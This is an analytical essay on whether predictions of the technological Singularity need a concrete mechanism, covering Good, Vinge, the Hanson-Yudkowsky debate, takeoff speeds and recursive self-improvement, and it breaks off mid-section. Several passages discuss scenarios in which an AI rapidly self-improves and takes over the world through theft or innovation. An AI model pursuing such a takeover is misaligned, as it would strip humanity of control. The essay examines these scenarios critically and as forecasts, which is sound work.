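# Whether the Singularity can be described without a concrete mechanism

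## What the Singularity claim says and what a mechanism would add

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a predicted transition in which machines far more intelligent than people appear and the world then changes extremely fast. The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning behind it in the 1960s, and the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the name in a 1993 essay. Critics have long complained that people who predict the Singularity do not explain how it would come about. Some of those people reply that they don't need to, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way that nobody can describe in advance.

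### Good and Vinge

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, described an early version of the idea in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but making it a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow, which he defined in a note as far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science, and he guessed it would come in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely. He also saw no need to work out how the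 machines would communicate with one another, because they would suggest a method themselves.

Three years later, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument into a single paragraph that writers on the subject still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

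By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it surpasses them at design. The intelligence explosion does not follow from the definition, because better machines might arrive slowly, or each might improve on the last by less and less, and Good's paragraph contains no rates. The philosopher David Chalmers later recast it as a formal argument with explicit premises. Good did offer a theory of the first machine. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he tried to explain its behaviour with a modified version of the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of brain cells act together as units of thought. He offered no theory of the later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design, and asked only "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

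In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes: computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; interfaces might become so intimate that their users would count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. He noted that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his dates mainly on hardware's steady improvement.

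Vinge expected rapid change because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. He also saw no reason why these minds could not create still more intelligent successors in even less time. He called this event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already reported a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

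### Three ideas in one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's idea a proper critical hearing. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, recounts that he invited 34 people to comment, that thirteen did, and that Vinge replied to them before a two-week open discussion on an email list. One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, pointed out that people were using "the singularity" for at least three different things. Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, reproduces his definitions in the course of arguing that futurists should drop the word:

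- Verticality is a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence, as Bostrom used the word there, is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability is a date after which forecasters can say nothing about the future, apart perhaps from what follows from the laws of physics alone.

Vinge's essay contains all three. His definition, in which models are discarded, is about unpredictability. Elsewhere he calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and a few pages later he says the same of the "intellectual runaway", which is closer to verticality.

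Accelerating technology, superhuman AI and unpredictability don't have to occur together. Technology could accelerate sharply without a superhuman mind behind it, as von Neumann seems to have imagined. Superhuman AI could arrive and change the world over decades. Many things are also unpredictable for reasons unrelated to AI or acceleration. Tyler points to chaos, the growth of small uncertainties into large ones, which has always limited forecasts.

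Tyler's main complaint concerns verticality. An exponential curve has no special point. A quantity that doubles every two years keeps doubling at that rate all along the curve, and it is finite at every date. A singular point in the mathematical sense requires a steeper kind of curve, such as 1/(T − t), which grows without limit as the time t approaches the date T. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, meaning that the curve would reach infinity at a definite date if its equation continued to hold. Vinge did not necessarily mean this. In the slides for a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) compared his use of the word to a place in mathematics where some regularity is lost, and added that nothing there need become infinite. Tyler's complaint therefore applies more to the name than to the prediction.

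Unlike the other two parts of the claim, unpredictability concerns what forecasters can know, not what machines will do. Vinge wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". Anyone who takes that wall literally cannot consistently describe what lies behind it, including a mechanism. The demand for a mechanism therefore applies to the other two parts, that superhuman machines will come and that very fast change will follow.

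### Three steps and the terms for them

"Superintelligence" now usually means a system that far exceeds the best human minds at practically all intellectual work, a stricter meaning than Bostrom gave it in 1998. Getting from AI below human level to a world transformed by such a system takes three steps. Someone has to build AI of roughly human level, AI has to get from there to superintelligence, and then the superintelligence has to turn its thinking into changes outside the computer, such as medicines, factories or weapons.

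Each step needs its own explanation, because success at one does not guarantee the next. For example, in his essay, Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running very fast weakly superhuman, but speed alone may not lead to anything deeper. He asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living", run at high speed, would ever add up to a human insight.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* divides the step from human level to superintelligence into two questions: how much more capable than people AI can become, and how much time and resources it would need to get there. AI could eventually become far more capable than people but take a long time to do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade. Such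 AI would not have to be superintelligent, so some large effects on the world might not require superintelligence.

The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A short takeoff is usually called fast and a long one slow, though Vinge used "hard" and "soft" in 2005. He described a soft takeoff as lasting years, and said people may still argue afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff, in his account, might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning.

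In a local takeoff, one project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and early advocate of the Singularity, devotes a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to the contrast between local and distributed explosions. How long a takeoff lasts doesn't determine whether it is local. A takeoff could be over in months and still involve a dozen competing companies, and one company could build an unassailable lead over ten years.

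Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which people or machines use AI to improve AI. A programmer who uses a model to write the training code for the next model is a loose example. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by this loop, with AI systems designing better AI systems. *Intelligence explosion*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people sometimes call this the singularity. Separating the two is useful because Vinge's biological route could produce superhuman minds without any AI that designs AI.

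A loop may also run for years without exploding. Much depends on its generation time, which is the time from one AI system to its successor. At least as much depends on the returns to cognitive reinvestment, which are how much further improvement comes from using added intelligence to improve intelligence. And there may be a bottleneck, an input such as experiments, chips or time that limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are.

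### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers of science have debated for decades what a mechanism is, mostly with biology in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* gives arguably the first definition in the recent debate, in which the philosopher Stuart Glennan (1996) described a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, instead described mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. In plainer terms, a mechanism is an account of the parts, steps and causes by which one state of affairs produces another.

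When one nerve cell excites another, the regularity is that the second cell fires after the first. The mechanism is that an electrical pulse reaches the end of the first cell, which then releases a chemical. The chemical crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the second cell, which open channels and change that cell's voltage. Knowing the mechanism, and not just the regularity, lets someone work out how long the signal should take and predict that a drug that blocks the receptors will stop it.

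The Singularity fits these definitions awkwardly because it would happen only once, and a single event has no regularity. Passes through the loop could be regular, since there would be many of them, so a mechanism for the Singularity would have to be mainly an account of how one pass works. Glennan's causal laws are harder to supply, because nobody has a law that relates an AI system's intelligence to how much it can improve its successor.

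A mechanism also lets forecasters take the inside view, which means reasoning about the causes at work in the particular case. Without one, they can take only the outside view, which means relying on the record of similar past cases. The Singularity has few similar cases, and the closest Vinge could find was the rise of humankind among the animals.

### Four levels of description

Some descriptions of the Singularity contain much more mechanism than others. The sentences below all describe the same transition, from AI that matches the best human researchers to AI far beyond them. The numbers and dates are made up.

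| Level | The transition, described at that level |
|---|---|
| Bare prediction | Not long after AI matches the best human researchers, AI will far exceed them. |
| Named feedback loop | AI that matches the best human researchers will design better AI, which will design better AI again, until AI far exceeds them. |
| Model with quantities | The first AI to match the best human researchers takes twelve months to design its successor, and each successor takes half as long as the one before, so ten generations take just under two years. |
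| Dated scenario | In January 2028 a company sets 100,000 copies of a model that matches its best researchers to work on training methods; they deliver a successor in January 2029 and that model delivers another in July; the company buys a new cluster of chips for it, and by December none of the staff can follow its work. |

Turing made a bare prediction in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes him as saying that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". An observer can do little but wait to see whether this comes true, because the prediction gives no cause to look for in the meantime and "not long" sets no deadline.

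Naming the loop supplies a cause. An observer can check whether AI is designing AI, and a critic can dispute a specific part of the loop, for example by arguing that each round will yield less than the last. Muehlhauser calls Good's intelligence explosion "a particular mechanism", and it has the ingredients that Machamer and colleagues require: machines are the entities, design is the activity, and the organisation is that each machine designs the next. This description still doesn't specify how fast the loop runs.

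Quantities can reverse the conclusion. In the table's model, the design times are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum never reaches 24 months however many generations there are. If each successor instead takes a tenth longer than the one before, because designers find the easy improvements first, ten generations take almost sixteen years. The description of the loop fits both cases and doesn't specify which figure to use. Vinge expressed his own doubts in quantitative terms in 2005, when he suggested that the Singularity might fail if the best possible software improved only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that every tenfold gain in hardware produced the same fixed gain in software. Yudkowsky thought Vinge was right, but he also wanted this level of description. In a message that Hanson (1998) quoted on the email list, he wrote that debate would require "a specific model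 using challengeable assumptions".

A dated scenario goes further by specifying which actors do what, with which resources, and in what order. Its author has to say where the chips come from, which the model's arithmetic leaves out, and events can contradict the scenario well before anyone knows how the takeoff ends. But every added detail also has to come true, so the full scenario is always less probable than the loop it illustrates. Detail also isn't evidence, since it can be written without any research, as the scenario in the table was.

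A forecaster can also describe different steps at different levels. Vinge was most specific about first reaching superhuman intelligence, for which he gave a hardware trend and a range of dates. For what would follow, he described the loop and predicted shorter time scales, but gave no figures. Of the state of the world a month or two after the event, he wrote, "I have only analogies to point to".

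## The demand that proponents say how it would happen

Critics of the Singularity have rarely asked for a blueprint. Hanson set a much lower standard for his own forecast that the world economy might come to double every week or two. He admitted that this sounded crazy and that economists knew little about what had driven earlier jumps in growth, but he thought readers should have "at least a sketchy account" of how it could happen (quoted in Saint-Andre, 2006, *Uncharted Waters*). His account compared shares of income. Americans spent about 1.5% of their income on farming and 3% on transportation, so even miraculous progress in either would change little. About 70% of income paid for human labour, so machines that could replace most workers might change a great deal. Saint-Andre objected that farms and railways employ workers too. That's true, but Hanson's comparison still holds, because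 spending by sector and labour's share are two ways of dividing the same income.

Put together from the versions that critics have offered since 1998, their argument against the Singularity goes like this:

1. The Singularity would break with past trends, so the record of past progress gives it little direct support.
2. A prediction with so little support from the record deserves belief only if its proponents can give at least a sketch of the causes that would bring it about.
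3. Proponents have not given such a sketch.
4. Therefore the prediction does not yet deserve belief.

The conclusion is about belief, so a critic can accept it and still think that the Singularity might happen. That the Singularity would break with past trends is close to being true by definition. Hanson himself, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, described a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", though he thinks that earlier jumps in the growth rate offer some precedent. It's harder to judge whether proponents have given a sketch, because "how would it happen?" contains four questions, and someone may have a good answer to one and nothing to say about the rest:

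- What changes inside the machine? It might run faster, hold more in memory or work on different principles, and these need not have the same effect.
- Why does each improvement make the next one easier? Improvements could just as well get harder to find.
- Why would one project get ahead of everyone else? Only people who predict a local takeoff have to answer this.
- How does thought become power over the world? A brilliant plan for a factory is still not a factory.

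### The 1998 symposium

In the symposium that Hanson organised on Vinge's essay, the AI researcher Alexander Chislenko objected to people who project trends without analysing the mechanisms behind them. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He thought forecasters had done much the same with population, then energy use, then space travel, moving to a new trend each time a curve flattened, and were now excited about computer memory and speed. Chislenko also doubted that better hardware would change anything important inside the machine. If programmers can model the intelligence of a small insect today, he argued, a million times more memory and speed will give them a lot of very fast insects. Anything cleverer would need better design methods, which either slow humans would have to invent or programs would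 have to evolve.

Vinge accepted the point about fashionable curves, but replied that computing power deserved special attention because, unlike space travel, it plausibly has something to do with creating superhuman intelligence. This names a cause but doesn't answer the objection about fast insects. Elsewhere in his replies, he said he would bet against the Singularity if people went on building large systems by conventional software engineering, but would expect it if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Developers now build the most powerful AI systems by training neural networks on data, which is roughly what Vinge had in mind, although it took somewhat longer than he guessed. Observers can use a sign of this kind to judge which way things are going without knowing why.

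The philosopher Max More questioned the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically once AI reached human level, and that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More doubted that AI would move quickly from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to use it to make themselves smarter. He didn't see why AI should do better. A single AI might think much faster than a single person, but people can get the same benefit by dividing research among many. His comparison is weaker than it looks, because programmers can copy and edit a program, which cognitive scientists can't do with a brain. More did think that a superintelligence, once it existed, would find it easier to build something better still, so he doubted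 only that the first jump would be easy.

Max More expected a surge rather than a singularity. He argued against the assumption that the world would change suddenly, because a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Without advanced nanotechnology and robots, physical changes would take time. The writer Kevin Kelly later mocked the opposite belief as "thinkism".

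Vinge answered More on the speed of the transition by pointing to the analogy with evolution in his essay, in which minds outpace natural selection by running simulations. In *Singularity*, a message to the email list, Hanson (1998) complained that Vinge had rephrased his claim instead of analysing it. Hanson restated the analogy as a rule that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and found two problems with it. Progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become enormously faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress.

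Hal Finney, another participant, answered that many things influence the rate of progress, so faster processors could still be one of them, and that computers might so far have done too little of the world's thinking to make a difference. Both points are sound, but Hanson replied that making a difference was not enough, since Vinge was predicting an extremely large one. In his own contribution to the symposium, he had raised a similar difficulty with the example of an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter and then runs out of easy improvements. Ten days into the discussion, Hanson gave up, having decided that Vinge seemed to mean little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come along with superhumans.

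### UberTool and Engelbart

In 2008, Hanson was still asking how the Singularity would happen when he and Yudkowsky argued about fast takeoffs on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. When Yudkowsky protested that the idea of an intelligence explosion was I. J. Good's, not his own, Hanson answered that earlier descriptions had been "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail economists usually work out in arguments about growth. He asked Yudkowsky to name the best presentation of the idea so that he could criticise it.

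A few days earlier, Hanson had described an imaginary company called UberTool. In his terms, one type of tool aids another when people use it to improve the other. Aid can be circular, as when better lathes help to make better drills, which help to make better lathes. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, a set of tools can improve very quickly, though usually not for long. By Hanson's count, at most three such bursts in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

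Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists looking at a plan from a company called UberTool. The company thinks it has found the right set of tools to improve, and plans to spend millions on improving them. It will keep the main results to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince his readers that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky first answered that the tools would have to be an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming was too low a standard. An investor could agree and still not know how to recognise such an innovation beforehand.

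Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. By 1962 Engelbart understood that computer tools were unusually good at helping people make better computer tools, and he knew in some detail what they would look like. He then led a skilled team that worked for years to build them. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that he could take over the world, but Hanson thought his circumstances were close to ideal for an UberTool. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

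Hanson doubted that Engelbart had merely missed a few key insights. He argued that even travelling through time to see a demonstration of modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. Hanson then asked why it is reasonable to expect that a small team of AI minds could rapidly improve itself and take over the world, if it isn't reasonable to expect this of UberTool.

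One failure can't prove that every loop of this kind fails, and Engelbart's is harder to interpret because the project lost its funding. It is more telling that, as far as Hanson could see, even before the money ran out the tools had not made the team radically productive at improving its own tools, the task where the loop should have helped most.

### Rewriting the thinker

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the human brain. In a November 2008 comment, he attributed the success of human brains and the failure of Engelbart's team largely to a few factors, including what he called recursivity, which is how quickly the things a competitor produces feed back into its resources or its own structure. He later wrote a post titled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". The reasoning goes back to a post from June, five months before Hanson thought of UberTool.

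In that post, as Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint it, Yudkowsky describes evolution and human thought as optimization processes, which can find the very few good designs among a vast number of bad ones. He distinguishes each process from its products. Natural selection produces cats, but cats do not redesign natural selection. Scientists produce science with brains that have the same parts as the first farmers' brains. Occasionally a product does improve the process, as sexual reproduction did for evolution and as writing and science did to some extent for human thought. Yudkowsky believes that everything went faster afterwards. But the first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rewrite his own brain to follow it. An AI that fully understood its own design could make that sort of change, and the improved AI would then look for the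 next one.

Suppose a team needs 100 days to produce a better set of tools, with 70 spent thinking, 20 typing and looking things up, and 10 waiting for test results. Tools like Engelbart's can eliminate the 20 days of typing and looking things up, but every round after that still takes 80. If the thinker is instead a program that doubles its speed of thought in each round, the 70 days of thinking become 35, then 17.5, and the round shrinks towards the 10 days of waiting. So Yudkowsky has given a real reason why improving a mind could differ from improving a tool like the computer mouse. But he hasn't given a reason to think that the program could keep doubling its speed, and even if it did, each round would still take at least 10 days.

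Yudkowsky considered whether each equal step of improvement might need exponentially more rewriting than the last. He answered that natural selection had worked on the ancestors of humans with roughly constant force and did not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step. That is evidence about evolution, which was not rewriting itself as it went. He wrote that his whole case was reasoning by analogy and good at best for qualitative predictions. He also accepted that a weak AI would get nowhere, just as a chimpanzee would if told to rewrite its own brain.

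Yudkowsky had ranked changes to the process far above changes to its products. Hanson could find no theoretical argument for this ranking, but he saw a way to test it against history. If Yudkowsky was right, the largest increases in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and much smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson consulted a list of dramatic events in the fossil record. It includes the first cells and the first sexual organisms, as Yudkowsky would expect, but also filamentous bacteria and the first multicellular animals, which Yudkowsky had not mentioned. Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky had not said why the gains should be unequal. In November he still did not see why advantages would accumulate faster for an AI than for a team of human toolmakers.

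### A theory of cities, and one team's secret

Another of Hanson's thought experiments, *Is The City-ularity Near?*, starts from the price of land in and around New York, which a 2008 analysis put at $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. The land is valuable mainly because of how the city is organised, since people pay to be near other people. Yet much of that organisation dates from the time of horses and typewriters, and nobody understands at a deep level why it works. Suppose that some very clever people discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design a far better city. Each improvement makes the city more attractive, which raises the gain from the next. People pay trillions to move in. The designers spend the money on better theories and cities, and finally on a war machine to enslave everyone else.

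Hanson says people don't worry about a sudden breakthrough in city design because they don't believe one flash of insight could produce a theory of cities. Cities work well when a great many details are right, and anyone who builds one from scratch has to be very sure which changes are good ideas. He thinks minds are also vast structures whose parts depend on each other, so they too improve best by small steps.

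The parody works because it has the same spiral of gains that people describe in an intelligence explosion, and the spiral isn't enough to make it believable. But it is much less clear that minds are like cities. Planners can't make thousands of copies of a city, change one thing in each and find out within a day which works best, but programmers can do something close to this with software. Small insights also don't have to come slowly. On the email list in 1998, John Clark asked Hanson what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson said he would need to hear why the rate would rise, which returned them to the question of why each improvement should make the next one easier.

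Hanson set out the case against a local takeoff most compactly in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In the scenario he attacks, a small team finds a big innovation in the architecture of its AI, then quickly finds several related ones with the AI's help. The AI becomes better than the rest of the world put together at stealing resources or at innovating, its resources grow, and within days or months it takes over. Hanson likened this to a comic book plot. Still, "theft or innovation" is a more definite answer to how thought becomes power than many proponents have given, and anyone who believes it can try to say which of the two they mean.

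The scenario requires powerful architectural innovations that nobody has discovered yet, and a team that can find them first and keep them secret for long enough. Hanson listed fifteen reasons to doubt it, including that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research and that a few geniuses do not produce most research progress. One reader commented that the works Hanson cites do not support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed. A year later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind the large language models that followed. The transformer's success makes it hard to argue that architecture matters only modestly. But Google did not keep the design secret, and its rivals built on it within a year or so, which is much closer to what Hanson expected.

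In a June 2008 post, *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson had given general reasons to expect leads to shrink. When people share information well, others can take up a new insight before its discoverers displace them. It is also hard for one group to pull away when groups depend on each other. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. A reader commented that a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers, where competitors would find it far harder to copy than farming or industrial methods. Whether leads shrink depends on secrecy, publication and theft, so neither side can settle the question by reasoning about intelligence.

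### Two theories with a missing mechanism

Even if proponents have answered few of these questions, the critics' argument still depends on the premise that a prediction doesn't deserve belief without a sketch of its causes. Scientists have sometimes been right to believe things whose causes nobody could explain.

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and some rock formations continue from one to the other. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile, are found only in southern Africa and South America. Wegener's explanation of what could move a continent was much less convincing. He suggested tidal forces and a force from the Earth's rotation that would push land away from the poles, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that such forces were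 far too weak. Most geologists rejected drift for decades. In the 1950s and 1960s, magnetic measurements on land and at sea showed that the continents had moved and that new sea floor forms along ridges in the oceans. By about 1970 most geologists had accepted plate tectonics, in which the continents ride on moving plates, though they still disagreed about what drives the plates.

The premise is false if it means that nobody should believe a claim without knowing its mechanism. Jeffreys had refuted the forces Wegener proposed but not the drift itself, and geologists eventually accepted drift mainly because of evidence that it had happened. This precedent gives only limited support to proponents of the Singularity. Drift had left traces in rocks and fossils, but a future event leaves none, so the case for it has to depend much more on an account of causes. Wegener also got the speed badly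 wrong. He thought longitude measurements showed Greenland moving away from Europe by more than ten metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres. Without a working theory of the forces, he had little to check his figure against, and anyone who predicts a takeoff within months without giving a mechanism has the same problem.

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection is a different case, because it contained a mechanism from the start but lacked one part of it, an explanation of how inheritance works. Living things vary, they pass on their traits, and more are born than can survive, so useful variations should accumulate. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that the gap could be fatal to the theory, because if offspring are a blend of their parents, an advantage will soon disappear. If an animal that can run 8 km/h faster than the rest mates with an ordinary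 one, their young will be only 4 km/h faster, and the next generation only 2 km/h faster. The theory of inheritance that Darwin published the next year was wrong. Gregor Mendel had already reported from his experiments with peas that inherited factors pass on whole, but few biologists noticed until 1900. Around that time most biologists accepted evolution, but many doubted that natural selection was its main cause. Between the 1910s and the 1930s R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright worked out mathematically how selection could build on small advantages.

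Darwin had good reason to believe in natural selection before anyone could explain inheritance, partly because pigeon breeders had produced startlingly different birds by choosing which ones to mate. But Jenkin was right to press him on inheritance. If traits blended, variation and selection would still occur as Darwin described, but very little change would accumulate, and nobody could tell from his description alone whether traits blended. Good's argument similarly leaves out the returns to cognitive reinvestment. The closest equivalent to Darwin's pigeons would be AI systems that improve other AI systems under observation. Researchers could then measure whether the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next before anyone can explain why.

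## Predicting the outcome without knowing the path

Proponents without a mechanism have two defences, which people often confuse. The first is that nobody can know anything about the world beyond the Singularity, so critics are asking for something impossible. The second is that people can know the result without knowing the steps, just as a beginner playing a chess master knows who will win. These defences conflict, because knowing the result means knowing something about the world beyond the Singularity.

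### The opaque wall

In 1993 Vinge wrote that the Singularity would do away with every earlier rule, possibly in an instant. He called what lay beyond it unknowable, and compared people faced with posthumans to goldfish faced with people. This is a stronger claim than saying the future will be surprising, because no amount of information would let a goldfish understand its owner's job.

Several contributors to the 1998 symposium on Vinge's essay thought this went much too far. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can foresee how present actions will affect the world after the Singularity, nobody has any reason to try to make it go well. A company choosing between two sets of goals for its AI would have no basis for preferring either, a conclusion few people who talk about the wall would accept.

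Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere that grew at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought economics would give some idea of how they would behave. And because people would build the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, and anyone who knew those values would know roughly what sort of world it would aim for. These predictions depend on assumptions that critics can at least dispute. For example, a superintelligence that wanted nothing from other stars might not colonise space.

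Hanson objected to Vinge's goldfish comparison, which puts all creatures on one scale of intelligence and assumes that those lower down can't understand those much higher up. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, a barrier that humans crossed when they acquired language. Another participant argued that people can follow any set of rules step by step, so a superior mind would differ from theirs as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes, rather than as a computer differs from a wristwatch. That may be right in principle, but it isn't much help in practice if a plan takes a thousand years to read and someone has to respond to it this week. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, as it usually does. He noted that Vinge admitted that he enjoyed thinking about what would come after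 the Singularity, and asked him to rebuke the fans who scolded other people for trying.

The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unknowable" could mean. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but forecasters had good reason to think it very likely. A future is unpredictable in Vinge's sense only if nobody has grounds for thinking any outcome more likely than any other. Nielsen thought science could at least exclude some outcomes. Relativity makes it very unlikely that anyone will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts known since the 1920s. So people can find limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about future politics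 and economics, which most people would care about more.

Anders Sandberg, another contributor, complained that many discussions stop when someone says that nobody can predict anything, much as religious discussions stop when someone invokes the will of God.

These replies refute the claim that nothing can be known, but not the milder claim that people can't foresee the particular ideas of a mind much cleverer than their own. If they could, they would have had the ideas themselves. In a 2007 essay on the blog of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky described an "Event Horizon" school that starts from this point. Its members argue that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play as well as Deep Blue, and they conclude that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. They are right about the moves, but anyone could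 have predicted that Deep Blue would beat a beginner.

### The chess master

Yudkowsky worked out this second defence in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay from October 2008. He imagined the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. He would predict either man's next move by looking for the best one he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. He concluded that his belief that Kasparov is the better player is about how the game will end. He assigns more probability to the vast class of final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a loss by Kasparov would be evidence against his belief.

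Yudkowsky's everyday example is a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. He doesn't need to know where in the city they start, but he does need to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the roads. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by working forwards from their present positions, but Yudkowsky predicts where the car will end up by starting from the destination.

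*Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, uses a thought experiment to show how odd this knowledge is. Suppose that in every position Yudkowsky assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make, and a machine then picks a move at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky is exactly as unsure of the machine's next move as he is of Kasparov's, but the machine is a much worse player. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, and each time Yudkowsky can narrow the choice to three equally likely moves, one of which is a fatal blunder. Kasparov avoids the blunder every time. The machine avoids it with probability 2/3 on each move, so its chance of avoiding it all game is (2/3)⁴⁰, or about one in eleven million. Yudkowsky could therefore list everything he expects of each separate move and still leave out his most confident prediction, that Kasparov will win.

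One reader of that essay pointed out that an opponent who moved at random would surprise him just as much, and that the more the moves surprised him, the surer he would be of winning. Unpredictability is not a sign of skill, so the observer must have learned about the opponent's skill in some other way.

An observer who can predict an outcome without knowing the path has usually seen a track record. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. The commenter could predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating would come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Engineers know exactly how a thermostat works, whereas people know almost nothing about how Kasparov chooses his moves and rely on his record of repeatedly beating ordinary masters. A superintelligence doesn't have a record yet, so proponents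 have to infer its skill from something else.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, use the same kind of reasoning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a story of an AI takeover as an illustration. They distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will end up.

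Predicting that the ice cube will melt is much safer than predicting who will win the chess game. Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had already argued over a similar example, a pinball that always ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine. One of them explained that someone who knows the odds of a left or right bounce at every bumper can calculate that the ball will reach the hole, without supposing that the ball wants to get there, but that the odds of each of Kasparov's moves, as the observer sees them, wouldn't reveal that he is going to win. To predict that, the observer has to know that he is trying to win and is good at it. Physicists have a well-tested account of why ice melts, so the ice cube is not really an example of predicting without a mechanism.

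Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its case depends on an intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly argue for. The chess comparison can't make up for this, because it assumes that the chess master already exists.

### Tic-tac-toe, roulette and a missing queen

To infer that the better player will win, an observer has to assume at least that he knows the rules, that the position is winnable, and that the player is skilled at this particular game. These conditions are so easily met when a beginner plays a master that nobody thinks to check them, but they fail in some other games.

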